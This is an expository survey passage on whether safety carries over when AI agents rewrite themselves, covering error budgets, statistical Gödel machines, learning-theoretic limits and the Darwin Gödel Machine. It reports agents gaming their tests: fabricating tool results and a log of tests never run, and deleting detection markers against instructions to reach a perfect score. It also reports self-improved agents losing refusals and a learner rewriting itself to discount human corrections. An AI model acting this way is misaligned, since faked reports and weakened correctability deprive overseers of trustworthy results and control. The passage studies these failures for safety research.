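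For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the same method again gives a first estimate of about 5,200 pairs below a million and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. Then someone notices that one of x and x + 1 is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the original probability of 1 did not allow for a reversal like this. It measured only the uncertainty due to chance, given the connections noticed so far. A successor that was "99% sure" in this sense might be wrong much more often than one time in a hundred.

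They are looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For instance, its estimates should add up properly and be consistent with proofs, and it should ignore repeated or irrelevant arguments. They know of no estimator that has all six.

None of the six conditions covers how the estimator views its own later estimates, which a parent would also need. A natural addition is that today's estimate should equal the estimate expected today after more arguments come in. Logical inductors satisfy a condition like this in the limit. A heuristic estimator can satisfy it only if the later arguments don't come from someone trying to sway the estimate. Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth. A component trying to get a rewrite approved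 could therefore present only the valid arguments in its favour, just as the other component proposed its bet only on tails.

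## Steps accepted on tests, and how errors accumulate

An agent that has neither a proof nor a trustworthy argument that its successor is safe can still run the successor on some tasks and keep it if it scores well. Any such test will sometimes pass an unsafe version, so the inductive step becomes "a safe version produces a safe successor with high probability". Whether the induction still holds depends on how the chances of failure accumulate over successive versions.

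### A fixed chance of failure and a shrinking one

Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe successor, independently of the other steps. The chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. With any fixed chance of failure per step, however small, the chance that every step succeeds approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

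The permitted chance of error could instead shrink, starting at 0.5% and halving at each later step. In a million runs of the whole line of agents, the first step would spoil at most 5,000 runs on average, the second at most 2,500, the third at most 1,250, and so on. However long the line continues, these numbers add up to less than 10,000, which is 1% of the runs. So the whole unending line is safe with probability at least 99%.

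This bound holds even if the steps do not fail independently. If several steps tend to fail in the same runs, the sum counts some spoiled runs more than once, so the true share of spoiled runs is smaller than the sum. The 37% figure, however, depends on independence. Without it, a fixed 0.1% chance of failure at each of 1,000 steps could leave the chance of no failure as high as 99.9%, if the same runs fail at every step, or as low as zero, if every run fails at exactly one step.

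The limit for each step has to hold whatever happened earlier. An agent that picks its own successors might drift towards proposals on which its test is less reliable, and the real chance of failure at step 2 would then exceed 0.25%.

The budget passes from parent to successor, like the theories in the line that counted down from T7. A version with a budget of b uses half of it on its own step and passes on the other half. The theories ran out after seven rewrites, but the budget never runs out, because halving a positive number never gives zero. Since the budget keeps shrinking, though, every generation has to test its successor more strictly than its parent tested it.

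### Statistical Gödel machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) built an acceptance rule on this idea in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their rule requires statistical evidence that a change raises the average score on a fixed set of test conditions, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is useful.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. The system freezes the candidate and the current version, then runs both on fresh test cases. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction λ of their current money on each case. If X is the candidate's score minus the current version's, each case multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. So a system that allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change can accept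 the candidate once the gambler has $40, and it can check after every case.

Let δ be the total budget for errors, for example 5%. At attempt k the system may use a level of

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)],

which gives 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These levels never add up to more than 5%. Rejected candidates use up budget too. If only accepted changes did, the system could retry useless changes at the 2.5% level until one got through.

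The theorem states the bound from the million runs, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never accepts a change that fails to raise the true average score. The score then never falls from one version to the next, so "scores at least as well as version 0" is an inductive invariant that holds with high probability. The attempts may depend on each other in any way, but each test must be valid given everything that came before it. The system must also be unable to alter the scoring, the test data or the record of the budget, which Wu and colleagues together call the protected verification layer. This is therefore another design with one part fixed.

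Stricter levels cost less than one might expect. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the candidate's true gain is μ, and the system wants at most a probability β of missing it. For a simpler test with a fixed number of cases, it is enough to use more than

(2/μ²)·(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

cases. With a gain of 0.02 and β = 10%, the first attempt needs about 59,000 cases and the thousandth about 158,000. The gain matters much more than the level, because an improvement half as large needs four times as many cases.

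However, progress eventually stops if the evidence per attempt is limited. Suppose no test result is more than B times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. Then an improvement passes attempt k with probability at most B·αₖ, and the expected number of accepted changes over the unending line is at most B·δ. With B = 1,000 and a budget δ of 5%, that is at most 50 expected changes. To keep improving, the system has to collect more and more evidence per attempt.

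### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, a program estimates the integrals of 36 functions by dividing each into a number of intervals, and it can modify itself only by changing that number. Its score is the share of integrals it estimates accurately enough. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes each. When the program adopted any change that looked better in eight comparisons, 76.5% of the sequences accepted at least one change that did not improve it. With the full procedure, none did. The full procedure also raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it required about nine times as many comparisons.

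Most of that benefit came from confirming each change on new samples. A rule that confirmed every change at a constant 5% level, with no overall budget, also made no errors, used fewer resources and finished with a very slightly higher score.

In simulations with invented gains and losses, the shrinking budget cut the share of lines with any error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it rejected enough real improvements to end with a lower score in all four settings. The simulated lines were short, at forty rounds, and the case for a shrinking budget is strongest for long ones.

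Wu and colleagues also applied the procedure to a small image classifier that proposed changes to its own training. On the sampled images, the first candidate corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the system adopted it. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had looked slightly better during development, but in the confirmation test it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the system rejected it. This single run with two attempts shows that the procedure works in practice, but it can't show how errors accumulate. The revised paper no longer counts some improvements from earlier runs as certified, because the plotted bounds do not support them.

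### What "better on the test distribution" leaves out

The budget limits how often the system accepts a change that does not raise the average score, but not how badly an accepted version can behave.

Suppose a candidate solves 2% more tasks than the current version but opens the safe once in every million tasks. A test of 25,000 tasks has only about a 2.5% chance of including such an event. Even if it did, one disaster would hardly change the average score unless it carried an enormous penalty. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

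The guarantee also covers only the conditions that the test cases represent. A more capable version may take on work that its ancestors never did, so test cases that were typical for version 0 can be unrepresentative by version 40. Updating the test to keep up requires a new argument, because a certificate under the old test does not apply to the new one. Wu and colleagues report that SEA, a broader framework from July 2026 that reuses one of their budget rules, does not prove safety when the system's own changes shift the data.

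Even the guarantee about the average would weaken if designers accepted any version that is "not much worse" than its parent, perhaps because it is faster. Scores could then decline gradually over successive versions, much as values can drift. Research from 2021 about approving updates to medical software, which Wu and colleagues cite as a forerunner, studied this kind of decline and called it bio-creep.

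### Every model the agent could reach

Fresh test cases are hard to obtain, so a self-modifying agent will often judge many proposals on the same data. Its choice then depends on that data, and the chosen proposal may score well only because the agent searched until it found one that fit.

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when learning remains reliable under these conditions. Their agent learns to answer yes-or-no questions from examples and can also change the family of predictors it chooses from.

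They measure a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the family contains a predictor for every possible pattern of answers. A family with a VC dimension of 1,000 can fit some set of 1,000 questions perfectly even if coin tosses decided the answers, so a perfect fit on those questions is no evidence that the predictor has learned anything.

The agent's rule for modifying itself determines which families of predictors it could ever reach. The theorem is that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if all the predictors in those families, pooled together, have a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some number of examples is enough to get close to the best predictor in the pool with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

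In one direction, the proof uses a standard result. If the pool has VC dimension K, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error measured on m examples differs from the true error by at most about

√((K + ln(1/δ))/m),

up to a constant, for every predictor in the pool at once. The agent can therefore choose any of them, for any reason, and the measured error is still reliable. In the other direction, a pool with infinite VC dimension can fit arbitrary answers to arbitrarily many questions, so no number of examples is enough in every case.

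Limiting each family separately is not enough. Suppose each version of a spam filter contains a single predictor, a fixed list of messages to block. A family with one predictor has a VC dimension of 0. But if the filter can rewrite itself to use any finite list, it can pick the list that matches its examples exactly without learning anything that helps it classify tomorrow's messages. The first version of the paper limited the families one by one, and the revised version corrects this by limiting the pool. Similarly, an induction over chosen successors has to cover every successor the parent may build, because the versions the agent didn't choose still affect how much evidence its choice provides.

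Wang and colleagues also propose an acceptance rule with two tests, which they call Two-Gate. The designers fix a pool of limited capacity in advance, along with a set of validation examples whose measured errors are off by at most ε for everything in the pool. The agent may accept a change only if:

- the new family lies inside the pool, and
- the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin.

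The measured error of each version can differ from its true error by up to ε, so a measured drop of at least 2ε + τ guarantees that the true error falls by at least τ. If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 0.05. Unlike the statistical Gödel machine, this agent can test any number of proposals on the same examples without using up more of an error budget, because the bound already covers the whole pool. But every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so with τ at 0.01, an agent that starts with an error of 0.30 can make at most 30 changes. The agent must also be unable to weaken the rule itself.

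Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can destroy its ability to learn even if it accepts a change only with a proof that the change immediately increases utility. If the utility includes a small bonus for capacity, and the agent can always add capacity without fitting its data any worse, it will prove that each addition is an improvement and keep adding capacity forever. This result depends heavily on the bonus. Even so, the proofs are all correct, and they fail to protect the agent because they are about immediate utility rather than the ability to learn.

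The paper's experiments appear only in its first version. The first compares an agent that follows Two-Gate with one that keeps adding capacity. The Two-Gate agent makes a few early changes, stops, and ends with a test loss of 0.350, while the other ends at 0.409. In a second experiment, the family of predictors stays fixed and the agent changes how it trains. Limiting the total size of its training steps keeps the gap between training and test performance small.

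The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than such guarantees allow, so an agent outside the boundary may still do well, though it has no general guarantee of this. An agent inside the boundary has a guarantee only about its prediction errors on data like what it has seen.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

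The best-known system that accepts its own rewrites on tests has no statistical guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, and use programming benchmarks instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays fixed. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent and adds it to the archive.

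Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included finer-grained editing tools and making several attempts at a task before picking the best. A comparison system in which the original agent wrote all the changes did worse, as did one that kept only its latest version. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never used for self-improvement, so the gains did not come only from fitting one benchmark.

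A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that did score below their parents. Zhang and colleagues see accepting such versions as a strength, because a poor version can lead to a good one. The system therefore tries to preserve only the ability to edit code at every step, and it checks that ability on only ten tasks.

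A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes more account of successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) says that the system guides its search with a score for a whole clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants. This score is a better measure of what an agent leads to than the agent's own score, but it is still only an estimate.

### Gaming the test

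Zhang and colleagues found that the underlying model sometimes wrote the text of a tool call and made-up results without using the tool. In one case it produced a log of six passing tests that it had never run. According to Sakana AI, the fake log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

Researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from imitating tool calls. The system's code inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so the scoring program could detect an imitated call by finding a marker in the model's own text. The maximum score was 2. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting made-up tool results from the output. Another scored 2 after only two modifications in its line because it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, which left the scoring program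 nothing to detect.

The scoring functions were hidden from the agents, and cheating was more frequent when they were visible. But the agents could edit the code containing the markers, which were part of the test. Error budgets would not have helped, since more samples would only have confirmed the perfect score. People caught the change because the archive records every modification, which works as long as people can read the changes faster than the agents make them.

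In systems such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the procedure for modifying the agent is also editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Designers of these systems therefore have more code to keep separate from the test.

### Measurements of safety across self-modification

Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour in the agents they reviewed, but their benchmarks measured programming ability. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety directly, before and after several kinds of self-improvement.

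They tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains itself on tasks aimed at its recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a test of risky computer tasks, its unsafe completion rate rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The trained agent no longer refused some harmful instructions that the original had refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites. This result covers only one starting agent and one later version. It is also weak evidence about whether safe agents have safe successors, because an agent that completes 39.5% of such tasks unsafely fails the base case.

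A result for SE-Agent, a different system with a similar name, bears more closely on the inductive step. SE-Agent writes programs and stores lessons from its past work, without changing the underlying model. It initially refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests. After three rounds of collecting lessons from ordinary software tasks, it refused 54.4%, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. If successors should inherit the property "refuses at least 99%", the property was lost in at least one round, which is enough to refute the inductive step for that property and that way of accepting changes.

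Shao and colleagues also trained two small models with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming tasks and solves them, and checked the models' safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined during training, which suggests that the damage builds up gradually. They also checked a customer-service agent with a growing memory every 10 rounds for 100 rounds. These experiments come closest to testing the induction step, but each follows a single line of versions and omits others the same system might have produced.

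In another experiment, the researchers wrote the agents' memories by hand. In more than 60% of cases, leading models did whatever had earned good feedback before, even when it went against the user's interests. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. The experiment shows how a successor could go wrong, but not how often self-modification produces successors that do.

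None of these systems had a safety test in its acceptance rule, so the declines don't show that such a test would fail. But a test of present behaviour could miss a change that matters later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually rewrites itself to give corrections less weight. Meanwhile, it performs as well as before and behaves acceptably. Their small simulation showed the same pattern. They propose that an agent should count as safe only if it and every descendant it could produce through permitted self-modifications stay correctable.

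To test an inductive step directly, researchers would sample many safe parents, let each produce successors under the real acceptance rule, and count how often a successor is unsafe. If they tested 3,000 independent parent-successor pairs and found no failures, they could rule out failure rates above about 0.1% per step with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure is about 37%. The bound applies to later steps only if later parents resemble the sampled ones, and after many rounds of self-improvement they probably would not.
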